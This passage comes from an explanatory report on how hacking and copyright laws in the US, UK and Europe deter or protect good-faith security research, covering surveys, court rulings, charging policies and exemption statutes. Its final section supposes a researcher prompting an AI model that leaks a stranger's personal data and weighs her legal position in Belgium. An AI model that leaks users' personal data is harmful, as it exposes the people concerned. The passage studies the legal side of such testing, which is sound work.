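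The economic totals are even weaker. Three of 17 firms said they had lost 50 or more employees to countries with more permissive laws. The CyberUp Campaign applied that proportion to the whole industry, multiplied the resulting 337 firms by 50, and announced that Britain might have lost 16,850 professionals. Its figure of £3 billion at risk counts the entire revenue of every firm that might have lost a contract. In a later briefing to Parliament, the campaign raised the possible losses to £4 billion and more than 18,400 people. When it invited people to take its next survey, in *CyberUp's 2024 Survey on the Computer Misuse Act 1990* (2024), it told them that their answers would help build an evidence base for updating the Act. The surveys are decent evidence that many people in the industry find the Act a nuisance, but they can't support national totals.

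### How legal risk reaches a researcher

Interviews can show how the laws deter research, but not how often. In 2018 the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American advocacy group, interviewed 20 security researchers, half of them academics. CDT had already published two reports on the need for legal reform, according to its statement in *The DMCA and its Chilling Effects on Research* (Schneier, 2018). The first interviewees suggested others, so the participants may have shared similar views. Nearly half named the DMCA as a significant legal risk, according to Gizmodo's *New Study Makes Clear Just How Risky It Is*. Some avoided any product with terms of service, while others thought such terms unenforceable and carried on.

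Security researchers also held back for reasons other than the law. Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities* describes interviewees who passed up projects, or kept their tools private, because the work might hurt other people. They would presumably have done the same under any law, so surveys that cover only legal fear may overstate how much research the law deterred.

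In the most detailed study, *Sticking their heads out above the parapets* (2026), Park and Thomas interviewed 36 researchers in Britain and the United States about 130 projects and incidents, along with eight professionals who support researchers in legal trouble. They chose researchers who had experience of legal risk, so the study can't show what share of the field has had such experience.

Prosecution is the most serious danger and one of the rarest. One interviewee spent many months in custody. *Research Threats*, a running list kept by the advocacy group disclose.io, includes a German programmer who was fined €3,000 after he found a flaw in software he was examining for a customer. Civil suits are rare too. Only two of the 110 people in the 2017 survey had ever been sued. The disclose.io list also includes an American city that sued a researcher after a ransomware gang attacked the city.

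Legal threats are much more common than lawsuits. In the 2017 survey, 22% of respondents had received a threat. In *Under Pressure* (2026), a pilot survey of security researchers and journalists, 69% said that someone had threatened them or their employer with legal action, though many of the journalists wrote about criminals and data breaches, which probably attract more threats than ordinary testing. A guide for researchers by the Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic (2024) gives advice on cease-and-desist letters because they are a common form of threat. A letter costs little to send and can work even if the legal claim is weak. One lawyer told Pisaniello, Park and Thomas (2026), in *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research*, that companies often gave up as soon as a lawyer appeared for the researcher, but this helps only researchers who can find a lawyer.

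An employer's or university's lawyers may not protect a researcher, because their client is the institution. Pisaniello and colleagues report that researchers' experiences with these lawyers were more negative than positive, and that people who had worked in both universities and industry generally felt better protected in industry. Researchers who hired their own lawyers were overwhelmingly pleased with them, according to disclose.io's summary of the study, *Above the Parapets*. An organisation can also limit its own research before anyone complains. In *Cybersecurity Research Should Not Be A Crime*, the Open Technology Institute, part of the think tank New America, says that concerns about CFAA and DMCA penalties limited which products it tested and which findings it published.

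Deterrence is easier to document at the publication stage because the work already exists. Park and Thomas's interviewees had withdrawn talks and suppressed results. In the 2017 survey, one person had destroyed their notes and another wrote, "I sat on a vuln for a decade". Some researchers accumulate a private stock of unreported flaws, which is dangerous. Three of Park and Thomas's interviewees said that someone had offered them "life-changing money" for their stock and their silence.

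Among the laws that Park and Thomas's interviewees said worried them, contract law came first by a wide margin, followed by the CFAA and then the DMCA. Hacking law therefore accounts for only part of the deterrence in each of these studies.

### What the sceptics get right

In 2014 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, opposed a DMCA exemption for security research. It argued that the exemption's supporters had produced very little evidence that researchers were declining to test, and that almost all software companies already had ways of working with them. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues ran an experiment to check the second claim. Two academics and two independent researchers wrote to 75 makers of consumer electronics and software, asking permission to test a product.

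The team left out companies that might never have received the request and those that stopped corresponding after the researchers declined a phone call. Of the remaining companies, 13 of the 33 asked by an academic gave permission, as did 2 of the 20 asked by an independent researcher. Four of the 15 companies that agreed wanted editorial control over what the researcher published. Only four people made the requests, so some of the gap between academic and independent researchers may reflect their personal reputations. Failing to reply to a request is also not the same as threatening the researcher. But if almost all companies had a working process for outside researchers, we would expect far more than 15 to have agreed.

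Other parts of the sceptical case are stronger. Prosecutions of good-faith researchers are rare, and the field grew under these laws. HackerOne's *The 2018 Hacker Report* (2018) says that the company's registered users had increased tenfold in two years. The number of published flaws has also risen. These facts are hard to reconcile with the claim that hacking laws crushed security research.

They fit quite well with the narrower claim that researchers moved away from companies and systems that might get them into trouble. A bug bounty, which pays people for reporting flaws, usually covers only the systems that a company has invited them to test. The count of published flaws also depends on how much software exists and how good the tools are. *Above the Parapets* notes that Anthropic reported 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects after AI models had made the search much faster.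 Anyone can examine open-source code on their own machine without permission, so a rise of that kind is weak evidence about whether researchers test a bank's website. The rarity of prosecutions is also weak evidence, because there would be few cases whether researchers ignored a harmless law or carefully avoided a frightening one.

Reliance on self-report remains a weakness of these studies. None of them compared the amount of research before and after a change in the law, which would be far better evidence. People may also blame the law for their silence about a flaw when they had other reasons. The headline *25 per cent of hackers don't report bugs* (2018) attributes that silence to companies having no disclosure policy. The complaint about campaigners applies fully to CyberUp and partly to CDT. It applies much less to the 2017 survey, which university computer scientists ran with money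 from the National Science Foundation and the Hewlett Foundation, although Hewlett also funded CDT's work.

### An illustrative calculation

Rare lawsuits can still deter people if each one is ruinous. In a hypothetical case, a company offers $2,000 for a serious flaw but has not said which tests it permits. A researcher estimates a 0.5% chance of a lawsuit that would cost her $500,000 in lawyers' fees, lost work and a settlement. Her expected legal cost is 0.005 × $500,000 = $2,500, so she would lose $500 on average even if she were certain to find the flaw. If she has only an even chance of finding it, her expected reward falls to $1,000 while the legal risk stays the same.

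Risk aversion makes the test less attractive still, because most people would pay more than $2,500 to avoid a 0.5% chance of losing nearly everything. Economists often model this by taking the logarithm of a person's wealth, so that losing half of it hurts a rich person as much as a poor one. If the researcher has $600,000 in all, the smallest reward *R* that would make the risk worth taking solves

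0.995 × ln(600,000 + *R*) + 0.005 × ln(100,000 + *R*) = ln(600,000)

and comes to about $5,270. For someone with $5 million, the same method gives about $2,630, barely more than the expected cost.

A 0.5% risk of a lawsuit is probably an overestimate for an ordinary test. Two of the 110 respondents in the 2017 survey had been defendants. If each respondent had worked on 20 projects, which is a guess, that is one lawsuit for every 1,100 projects and an expected cost of about $455. A $2,000 reward would easily cover it. A researcher who knew the odds would carry on with most projects and drop those that involved a hostile company or somebody else's live system. But many researchers don't know the odds and may drop safer projects too. The calculation also leaves out the benefit to the company's customers, so a test can be well worth running for the public even when it isn't worth the risk to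 the researcher.

### The likely size of the effect, and who bears it

The best estimate is that between a quarter and two-fifths of active vulnerability researchers in the mid-2010s had dropped or changed at least one project because of legal risk. This estimate rests mainly on one survey with a low response rate, so the true share could be well below that. The share of all research that was lost was probably much smaller, since someone who drops one target can usually find another, but nobody has credibly measured that share. Later studies don't show whether deterrence has since grown or shrunk.

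Most of the burden of these laws probably falls on independent researchers, who are a large part of the field. About half of the NTIA respondents did research independently. In the 2017 experiment, companies gave independent researchers permission far less often than they gave it to academics. Independent researchers also have no employer to pay for a lawyer when they receive a legal threat, though academics can't count on their universities for help either. Users of the untested products are worse off too, usually without knowing it, because a flaw that a researcher keeps quiet about may stay open until a criminal finds it.

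## American prosecutors and courts narrow the law, 2013–2022

### Aaron's Law and an unpublished policy

Swartz's death in January 2013 gave Congress a strong reason to narrow the CFAA. That June, Representative Zoe Lofgren and Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill called Aaron's Law. Wyden's office explained in *Wyden Introduces Much-Needed Reforms to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2013) that, under the bill, breaking a website's terms or an employment contract would no longer automatically violate the CFAA. The bill would also have stopped prosecutors from charging one act several times over or using an equivalent state offence to lengthen a sentence. Prosecutors had used one or the other of these methods against Drew, Auernheimer and Swartz.

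The bill never got a vote, Collier reported in *Will Congress finally update U.S. hacking law?* when its sponsors tried again in April 2015. The second version had a clearer test. According to LegiScan's *US HB1918* (2015), it defined access without authorization as knowingly getting around a technological or physical barrier to obtain information one has no permission to obtain. The bill died in committee, as did its Senate companion (LegiScan, *US SB1030*, 2015).

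That test would have cleared Drew, but possibly not Swartz, who changed his computer's identifying details after JSTOR and MIT blocked him. It also offered little protection to a researcher who gets past a login page to show that the page is insecure.

In September 2014 the attorney general sent federal prosecutors the Department of Justice's *Intake and Charging Policy for Computer Crime Matters* (2014), which listed eight factors to weigh before bringing a CFAA case. They included the sensitivity of the data, the effect on the victim, and whether another jurisdiction could handle the case. Prosecutors also had to consult the Computer Crime and Intellectual Property Section (CCIPS), the department's specialist unit in Washington. Under the policy, a federal prosecution "may not be warranted" if someone had only broken a website's terms, but the policy did not mention security research.

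Even that limited reassurance wasn't available to researchers at first, because the department didn't publish the memo for two years. It released the text in October 2016 during a lawsuit, according to The Intercept's *Justice Department Releases Guidelines on Controversial Anti-Hacking Law* (2016). The Intercept's publisher was one of the plaintiffs.

### Permission to break a digital lock

The first federal exemption of this period for good-faith security research came from copyright officials. The Librarian of Congress grants the DMCA's temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. In 2015 academics, patients with medical implants and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, asked for exemptions for security research. Carmakers, medical device makers and software companies opposed them, arguing in part that manufacturers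 often gave outsiders permission to test.

The exemption published in the Federal Register (2015), the government's official journal, was limited to consumer devices, voting machines, land vehicles and some medical implants that no patient was using. The Register of Copyrights refused to include all software because the evidence had concerned consumer products, and an open-ended exemption would have reached nuclear power plants and air traffic control. Regulators for transport, the environment and medicines also had reservations, so researchers had to wait a year before relying on most of the exemption, though they could start on voting machines at once.

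Opponents also wanted researchers to report flaws to the manufacturer before publishing. The Register did not write such a rule because opinion was too divided. Instead, researchers had to use what they learned "primarily to promote the security or safety" of the devices or their users. The Justice Department later borrowed this wording for its charging policy.

The most troublesome condition was that the research could not violate any other law, including the CFAA. A researcher who broke an unrelated rule could therefore also lose protection under copyright law. Rapid7 (2018), a security company that campaigned against the condition, gave county electrical codes as an example. The Justice Department and NTIA supported removing the condition in 2018, but the Register declined, noting that Congress had included it in the DMCA's own exemption for security testing. She also found too little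 evidence that it had deterred anyone.

TLPC's *Section 1201 Security Research Exemption* explains that the Register did relax other conditions that year. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, represented two of the computer scientists who had asked for the changes. The condition about other laws was removed in 2021, after the Justice Department supported the change again. Rapid7 (2021) thought the effort would probably have failed without the department's support.

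| Condition | From 2015 | From 2018 | From 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What researchers may test | Listed types of lawfully acquired device | Any lawfully acquired device, or another system with its owner's permission | Unchanged |
| Setting | A controlled environment designed to avoid harm | An environment designed to avoid harm | Unchanged |
| Breaking another law | Loses the exemption | Loses the exemption | Keeps the exemption, but the other law still applies |

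The Federal Register's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2021) states that the exemption gives no safe harbor under other laws. The exemption makes it much safer to take apart a device one has bought, but it doesn't protect people who test somebody else's server without permission. The Librarian of Congress must renew it every three years, and in 2024 declined to add a separate exemption for research into bias in AI systems.

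### Sandvig v. Barr

The lawsuit that made the 2014 memo public concerned research into discrimination. Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University, wanted to know whether hiring websites ranked candidates differently by race or gender. They planned to post fictitious jobs, create fictitious applicants and compare the rankings. To avoid misleading real users, they would state in each posting and profile that it was not real. The websites' terms prohibited false information, so in 2016 Wilson and Mislove, with other researchers and The Intercept's publisher, asked a court to rule that prosecuting such work would violate the First Amendment.

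In *Sandvig v. Barr*, the government argued that the researchers had no reason to fear prosecution, citing its charging guidance and officials' statements to Congress. Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected that argument in March 2020. The head of the Justice Department's Computer Crime and Intellectual Property Section had said that he did not expect such a prosecution, but had also testified that one was not "impossible". Bates quoted an earlier Supreme Court ruling that the Constitution "does not leave us at the mercy of noblesse oblige", and held that the researchers still faced a credible threat without an explicit promise not to prosecute.

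Bates then decided that the planned research was not a crime, so he did not need to rule on the First Amendment. He reasoned that websites' terms give poor warning of what is criminal because they are long, change often and go largely unread, and that making it a crime to breach them would turn each webmaster "into his own legislature". If the statute was still ambiguous after a court had tried every ordinary way of reading it, he held, the court should resolve the doubt in the defendant's favor.

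Judge Bates read the law to mean that people access a computer without authorization only if they bypass an "authentication gate", such as a password check that establishes who the user is. Wilson and Mislove planned to log in to accounts they had created themselves and pay any fees. Bates did not decide whether a letter ordering a particular person to stay away would make later visits a crime.

His ruling did not bind other judges, and it helps people who study how a website treats its users more than people who look for ways to break in, because testing an authentication gate often means trying to get past it.

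### Van Buren v. United States

The Supreme Court took up the same statute in the case of Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia. An acquaintance who was working with the FBI paid him to look up a licence plate in a police database. Van Buren ran the search from his patrol car with his own valid login, though he knew that his department allowed searches only for police work. A jury convicted him under the CFAA, and he received 18 months in prison.

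Federal appeals courts disagreed about whether people exceed authorized access when they use permitted access for a forbidden purpose. The First, Fifth, Seventh and Eleventh Circuits had held that they could, while the Second, Fourth and Ninth had rejected that view. In June 2021 the Supreme Court adopted the narrower reading by six votes to three. The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) summarises the ruling as holding that someone who may obtain information for one purpose does not violate the CFAA by obtaining it for another.

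Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion relied partly on the word "so". Under the statute, a person exceeds authorized access by obtaining information that he is "not entitled so to obtain". Barrett read "so" as referring to the method the statute had just mentioned, using a computer one has permission to access. If Van Buren could get the record that way, his reason for wanting it did not matter.

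She described the result as a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". A court asks whether the person could enter the computer at all, and then whether the particular file, folder or database was open to them. A nurse whose login opens every patient's chart has not exceeded her access by reading a neighbour's chart out of curiosity, although she may well have broken privacy law. She has exceeded it if her login opens only her own ward's charts and she gets into another ward's.

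The majority worried that the government's reading would make criminals of millions of people who use work computers for personal tasks or break websites' terms of service. The government pointed to its charging policy, but Barrett used the policy against it, because it said only that prosecution "may not be warranted", which left prosecutors free to bring such cases. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, compared Van Buren to a valet who has permission to park a car but takes it for a drive. Property law often limits permission by purpose, and Thomas saw no reason to treat computers differently.

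In a footnote to the opinion, Barrett declined to decide whether an owner can put files off limits only with technical barriers or also through contracts and policies. Suppose a company leaves a folder of customer records open to every user but forbids outsiders to look at it. An outside researcher who opens the folder commits no offence if only technical barriers count, but she may commit one if written rules count too.

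### The 2022 charging policy, element by element

On 19 May 2022 the Justice Department replaced its 2014 memo. Prosecutors could now charge unauthorized access only if nobody with the power to grant permission had allowed it under any circumstances, the defendant knew the facts that made it unauthorized, and a prosecution would promote privacy and cybersecurity. The current text is the chapter *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* in the department's manual.

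The policy partly answers the question in Barrett's footnote. To charge someone with exceeding authorized access, prosecutors must show that code or configuration divides the computer into areas, such as folders or accounts. A contract cannot create these areas, but it can put an existing one off limits by barring someone from it in all circumstances. The terms of a website open to the public cannot do this on their own. But after an owner clearly revokes a person's permission, for example in a letter that the person receives and understands, the department treats any further access as unauthorized. A company that dislikes a researcher's work can therefore put them at greater legal risk by sending such a letter.

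The Justice Department lists its instruction to decline cases of good-faith security research among the factors for deciding whether a case is worth bringing. It took its definition of such research from the Register of Copyrights' 2021 recommendation, but its wording refers to computers and online services. The DMCA exemption covers software on a device the researcher has lawfully acquired or has permission to test. The department's wording made the definition much more useful to people who test live websites.

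#### "Solely" for good-faith testing

The researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw. Many researchers also want a bounty, a publication or a reputation, but the better reading is that "solely" limits what they do inside the system, not why they chose the work. A locksmith who is paid may still be there solely to test a lock. Someone who finds a flaw and then browses the customer database for a competitor's prices has a second purpose on either reading, as does a journalist who uses a flaw to look for a story. The researchers in *Sandvig* would fall outside the definition because they weren't looking for security flaws, and would have to rely on the rule about websites' terms.

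#### Avoiding harm

The researcher must work "in a manner designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public". This requirement concerns how the work is designed, so a careful tester who unexpectedly crashes a server can still qualify. It is more lenient than the CFAA's lowest damage offence, which requires intent only for the access, not the damage. Avoiding "any" harm is difficult, though, because almost every test of a live system carries some risk. Morris's worm would not have met the requirement, despite its built-in limits.

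#### Using the results

The information must serve "primarily" to promote the security of that class of systems or its users, a looser test than "solely" that allows for a conference talk. The policy does not require researchers to tell the vendor first or to wait before publishing. McDanel, who warned customers after the company failed to act, would probably have met this condition. Auernheimer would have had a poor chance of meeting it because his group had talked about phishing.

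#### Extortion

A person who looks for flaws in order to extort the owner is not acting in good faith. When it announced the policy, the Department of Justice said that claiming to do research was "not a free pass". Threatening to publish a flaw unless the company pays is at least close to extortion. Asking whether the company pays for reports is some way from it, but a badly worded email can make that question look like a threat.

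#### Knowing the facts

Under the policy, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. This protects someone who enters an open database without realizing that it is private. It helps a skilled tester much less, because prosecutors can use the presence of a security measure, even one that failed, as proof of knowledge, and someone who sets out to test a security measure already knows it is there.

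#### Consultation before charging

Prosecutors must consult CCIPS before they charge anyone under the CFAA. If they want to bring charges against its written recommendation, they may first have to inform the Deputy Attorney General, the department's second-in-command. For a charge of exceeding authorized access, they need the Deputy Attorney General's approval. These requirements may protect researchers more than the wording of the definition does, because a prosecutor with little technical knowledge can no longer act on an angry company's complaint alone. The 2014 memo also required consultation, but it didn't require these further steps when prosecutors rejected the specialists' advice.

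Prosecutors have to judge both conduct and intent from the evidence, so a researcher's dated notes of what they planned, opened and deleted may be the best argument for dropping the case. But if the prosecutor were not persuaded, the same notes would prove that the researcher accessed the system.

### Testers the policy could not help

If prosecutors charge a researcher in breach of this policy, the researcher cannot ask a judge to enforce it. The policy also does not apply to state prosecutors. Two incidents from shortly before it took effect show how much these limits matter.

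In September 2019 Gary De Mercurio and Justin Wynn, who worked for the security company Coalfire, entered the Dallas County Courthouse in Iowa at night and set off the alarm. The state's court system had hired them to test its security and had authorized physical tests at five sites, according to *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026). The two men showed deputies their papers. Six law enforcement officials told them they were free to go, according to Diaz's press statement, *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (2026).

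Then the sheriff, Chad Leonard, arrived and had them charged with felony burglary. Reason's *Brickbat* (2026) reports that he said only he could authorize such a test because he controlled the courthouse. Prosecutors reduced the charges to misdemeanours and eventually dropped them. The two men sued, and in January 2026 the defendants agreed to pay them $600,000.

The dispute was about authorization, though hacking law was not involved because the break-in was at a building. The court system used the building and the county ran it, and each thought it had the right to decide whether to authorize the break-in. A cloud service raises the same problem when a customer invites testers onto servers that another company owns. Under the federal policy, permission from anyone with authority to grant it would be enough, but the parties can still dispute who had that authority.

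The Missouri case involved no break-in. In October 2021 Josh Renaud, a reporter at the St. Louis Post-Dispatch, found that a state website exposed teachers' Social Security numbers in the page's source code, which any visitor can display in a browser. According to emails described in the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Emails show Missouri officials ready to thank St. Louis Post-Dispatch reporter*, officials at first proposed thanking him. Governor Mike Parson instead called him a hacker and threatened him with criminal and civil action.

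A county prosecutor announced four months later that he would not bring charges. He said the case was not worth the money or resources, StateScoop reported. That decision about priorities left open whether reading a web page's source could be a crime in Missouri. Renaud said his actions had been entirely legal and that the decision did not repair the harm to him and his family, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Missouri governor labels reporter a hacker, threatens criminal prosecution*.

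Companies can also bring civil suits, though *Van Buren* narrows their claims under the CFAA because private plaintiffs rely on the same statutory definitions as prosecutors. The opinion also suggests that "loss" under the CFAA concerns technological harm such as corrupted files, which may make it harder for a company to sue over embarrassment alone. But a company can still sue for breach of contract. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit held for a second time that the data firm hiQ Labs probably did not violate the CFAA by copying public LinkedIn profiles. Later that year the trial court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ.

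### The argument over discretion

In its documents, the Department of Justice explained that it left these decisions to prosecutors because methods of attack change and because cases are technical and their facts vary. The 2014 memo therefore allowed a factor to weigh heavily in one case and hardly at all in another. *Department Releases Intake and Charging Policy for Computer Crime Matters*, the post that accompanied the memo's release, presented central guidance as a way to keep enforcement consistent and help the public understand it. In 2022, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said that the department had "never been interested in prosecuting" good-faith research.

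Prosecutorial discretion also partly addresses the old worry that every intruder would claim to be a researcher. With a policy, specialists can check the claim before anyone files a charge, and the department can correct a bad definition without waiting for Congress.

Lawyers who advise companies and testers generally welcomed the Justice Department's revised charging policy. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ's Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022) said it brought some welcome clarity. Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research* described it as turning a longstanding informal position into policy. EFF called it a good start but objected that it could not bind courts and left researchers exposed to civil suits. EFF also kept urging Congress to amend the CFAA.

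EFF's argument is stronger. If the department has never wanted to prosecute good-faith researchers, it would lose little by giving them a right they could enforce. Careful drafting can deal with much of the risk of false claims, for instance by requiring defendants to produce some evidence of good faith before the prosecution has to answer it. The McDanel prosecution also casts doubt on Monaco's account. Still, the policy gave researchers some protection in 2022, which Congress had twice tried and failed to do.

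### Permission in advance

System owners can remove much of the legal risk by authorizing tests in advance. Many companies publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which tells outsiders what they may test and where to send reports. Bug bounty programs also pay for reports. In 2017 the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit published a framework for such policies. It advised organizations to define the permitted systems and methods clearly, and to say that they would not take legal action over conduct that followed the rules.

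A bounty without such a promise can leave a researcher facing a legal threat. In 2017 the drone maker DJI offered the researcher Kevin Finisterre $30,000 for reporting exposed credentials and customer data. He found the proposed agreement unacceptable and said DJI had sent him a letter raising the possibility of a CFAA claim. He gave up the money and published his account.

A safe harbor is meant to prevent such disputes, and some owners also promise not to complain to the police about tests within the rules. The weak point is usually scope, since a policy may cover a company's main website but not its supplier's payment system, and a researcher may not notice when a test moves from one to the other. Companies often exclude attacks that overload a service or trick employees, and they may withdraw protection from anyone who opens more data than necessary.

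Permission also has to come before the access. After two men stole the data of 57 million Uber users and drivers in 2016, Uber paid them $100,000 through its bug bounty programme and had them sign agreements that falsely described the theft as research. In 2022 a jury convicted the company's security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstruction and of concealing a felony. The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction in 2025, rejecting his argument that the agreements had retroactively authorized the access. The ruling implies that a company's thanks afterwards do not undo an honest researcher's offence either, though they make a prosecution very unlikely.

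In September 2020 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued Binding Operational Directive 20-01, which gave federal civilian agencies 180 days to publish a disclosure policy. Each agency had to offer a safe harbor by committing to treat good-faith efforts to follow its policy as authorized and not to recommend or pursue legal action over them. It also had to accept anonymous reports. Agencies could start with a few systems but had to include all internet-accessible systems within two years. The directive did not cover national security systems, state governments or private companies.

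Outside the federal government, a safe harbor still depends on the system owner's consent, and most of the companies in the 2017 experiment did not agree to a test.

### The position in 2026

The department's manual still contained the May 2022 policy, unchanged, in May 2026, after a change of administration. The policy probably still stands in December 2026.

Congress has not added a research exemption to the CFAA, and proposals to raise the law's penalties have continued. The Obama administration asked for longer sentences in 2015. In 2025 Senators Mike Rounds and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the Cyber Conspiracy Modernization Act, which would increase the penalties for conspiring to commit CFAA offences. Neither proposal appears to have become law. If either did, a researcher whose good faith a prosecutor doubted would also risk heavier penalties.

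## European exemptions for security research, 2013–2026

### Three questions from a Dutch court

Dutch prosecutors had instructions on well-meant hacking nine years before the US Justice Department told its own prosecutors to decline such cases. In January 2013 the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a guideline on how organisations should receive reports of flaws, which until then, according to NCSC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), "were not received with open arms". In a letter to parliament published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, the responsible minister recounted promising to take the matter up with the prosecution service. That March the service sent prosecutors a policy letter with three questions to ask about a hacker who claimed good motives:

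- Did the person serve an important public interest?
- Was the conduct proportionate, meaning that it went no further than was needed to show the flaw?
- Could the person have used less intrusive means, such as telling the owner before telling anyone else?

A Dutch court had applied the same tests a month earlier. The defendant had overheard a login and password for a medical website, looked at several patients' files, and gone back the next day with a companion to view and print more. The companion phoned the company that managed the data, then immediately phoned a regional broadcaster. The court accepted that exposing weak protection of medical data was in the public interest. But it held that one or two files would have been enough and that the pair should have given the company time to respond.

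The best-known case after the policy letter concerned the Groene Hart hospital. The Openbaar Ministerie's *Jurisprudentie en praktijkvoorbeelden bij de OM-beleidsbrief Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2020), an annex to the prosecution service's later policy, describes it. In September 2012 a man found that the hospital ran outdated software, obtained a username and password from its server, and logged in on several days. He saw two medical files and the details of 496,064 patients, and sent screenshots to a journalist.

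In December 2014 the court in The Hague found that the defendant had served the public interest. It also accepted that he had used the least intrusive means, because he trusted the journalist to give the hospital time to act before publishing. But it convicted him because his actions were disproportionate. He had logged in again after reporting the flaw, and by his own account he had searched the records for a Dutch celebrity. In 2018 the same court convicted another man who had copied a few customer records by hand and then, though he could have stopped there, wrote a script that took the data of 80,000 people.

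Because these tests come from case law, a Dutch defendant can argue them before a judge, while an American defendant cannot enforce the Justice Department's policy. But according to the Openbaar Ministerie, a court can weigh these special circumstances only if the defendant has explained what he intended, so a researcher who follows a lawyer's advice to stay silent may lose the argument.

According to the annex, the tests are difficult, and prosecutors should bear in mind that ethical hackers make several decisions quickly, often without knowing the policies. If an investigation shows that a suspect followed the policy, prosecutors should close the file under the code for someone wrongly treated as a suspect, not the code for insufficient evidence.

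Many vulnerability reports never reach a prosecutor. In early 2013 two young researchers told the telecoms company KPN how to take over a modem it supplied to customers. KPN promised at once not to go to the police, invited them to present their findings at its head office, and gave them a T-shirt as a reward. It updated the modems before they gave a conference talk.

### From guidance to statute

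Dutch guidance did not change the hacking offence, so researchers still depended on a prosecutor's or judge's view of proportionality. Other countries wrote protections into law. In 2016, France allowed its national cybersecurity agency to receive a good-faith report without passing the reporter's name to prosecutors. Lithuania went further in 2021 and made some uninvited testing lawful. Researchers there must not disrupt the system, guess passwords or manipulate staff. They must stop once they find a flaw and report it within 24 hours to the organisation or the national cybersecurity centre.

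The European Union's NIS2 directive of 2022, which sets cybersecurity duties for important organisations, requires each member country to name a body that coordinates the disclosure of flaws. The directive's preamble encourages countries to adopt guidelines against prosecuting researchers and an exemption from civil liability, but does not require either.

Belgium legalised ethical hacking from 15 February 2023, even where the target has not consented. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium called this the first comprehensive national framework of its kind in Europe, according to PortSwigger's *Belgium launches nationwide safe harbor for ethical hackers*. In 2024 Belgium moved the rules into its law implementing NIS2. The new law replaced a general exemption from liability with one that covers only listed offences, as Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2025* (2025) explains. Mondaq's *Protecting ethical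 hackers under Belgian law* adds that the rules also cover targets that NIS2 does not regulate.

Portugal used its NIS2 law to add an exemption for security research, article 8-A, to its Cybercrime Law. The government published the change on 4 December 2025, and it took effect on 3 April 2026, according to Garrigues' *New legal framework for cibersecurity*. A researcher has to meet every condition in the article to qualify for the exemption. In September 2026 the Portuguese prosecution service's cybercrime office issued a note on how to apply the article. *Portugal clarifica quando os hackers não cometem crime* (Pinto, 2026) summarises the note.

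The Belgian column below follows the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's procedure, *Vulnerability reporting to the CCB*. The Portuguese column combines Pinto's summary with Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers*.

| | Netherlands (guidance and case law) | Belgium (statute) | Portugal (statute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Anyone who passes the three tests | Any person or company without intent to defraud or harm | Anyone whose only aim is to find flaws and improve security by disclosing them |
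| Reporting | Normally to the owner first, with no fixed deadline | To the owner and the CCB: a short notice within 24 hours of discovery and a full one within 72 | Immediately to the owner, the national cybersecurity centre (CNCS) and anyone whose personal data is involved |
| Barred techniques | No list; proportionality decides | Malware, denial-of-service attacks, phishing, other social engineering, spam, password theft, brute force, deleting data | Malware, denial-of-service attacks, phishing, other social engineering, password theft, deleting or altering data, unauthorised copying |
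| Payment | Owners may offer a reward | Only if agreed in advance | The researcher must not act for economic advantage |
| Publication | After the owner has had time to respond | Only with the CCB's consent | After a set or agreed period |
| Offences covered | Hacking | Unauthorised access, interception, altering data, hacking tools, breach of professional secrecy | Unauthorised access and interception |
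| Civil liability | Not covered | Covered for passing on what a report needs, but not for testing in general | Not covered |

The Belgian exemption is wider than the Portuguese one. It covers hacking tools, which German researchers had worried about since 2007. DLA Piper (2023) notes that employees of the targeted organisation can also rely on it, and that people who learn of a flaw through their work can report it without breaching professional secrecy. But a few targets are off limits without a written agreement, including the police, the armed forces, the intelligence services and the most important nuclear sites.

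The two statutes differ most on payment. In Belgium, a researcher who finds a flaw may not ask the owner for a reward, but may accept one under a programme that already existed. In Portugal, according to Pinto, prosecutors exclude from the exemption bounty hunters who look for flaws without the owner's knowledge in the hope of being paid. HackerOne's *A Safer Future for Security Research* describes the condition in milder terms, as a ban on "improper financial gain". HackerOne has a commercial interest in bounties, and the prosecutors' reading is the one that matters to a researcher deciding whether to test.

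In Portugal, a tester hired by the system's owner doesn't normally need the exemption, but article 8-A still requires the tester to report any flaws to the CNCS. Some companies may hesitate to commission a test if a state agency will receive the results.

### Case A in Belgium and Portugal

Suppose the leaking AI model in Case A runs on servers in Belgium and its developer has no disclosure policy. The outside researcher, who has no permission to test the model, types a series of prompts, and it returns what looks like part of a stranger's conversation, including a name and address.

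Prompting is not on the Belgian list of barred techniques, although a script that sends thousands of prompts might resemble a brute-force or denial-of-service attack. The researcher should stop as soon as she has enough to demonstrate the leak. The deadline is harder to meet, because language models invent plausible personal details and she may need several days to find out whether the stranger exists. The 24 hours start when she discovers a *potential* vulnerability, so it is safest to send the first notice while she is still in doubt.

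The full notice must contain precise steps to reproduce the flaw. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so she would have to include her prompts, the model version, and how often the leak appeared. European data protection law also makes her responsible for the stranger's details while she holds them. She must store them securely and delete them when the procedure ends. If she does all this and publishes nothing without the CCB's consent, she is probably safe from prosecution in Belgium. The developer could still sue her for breaking its terms of service.

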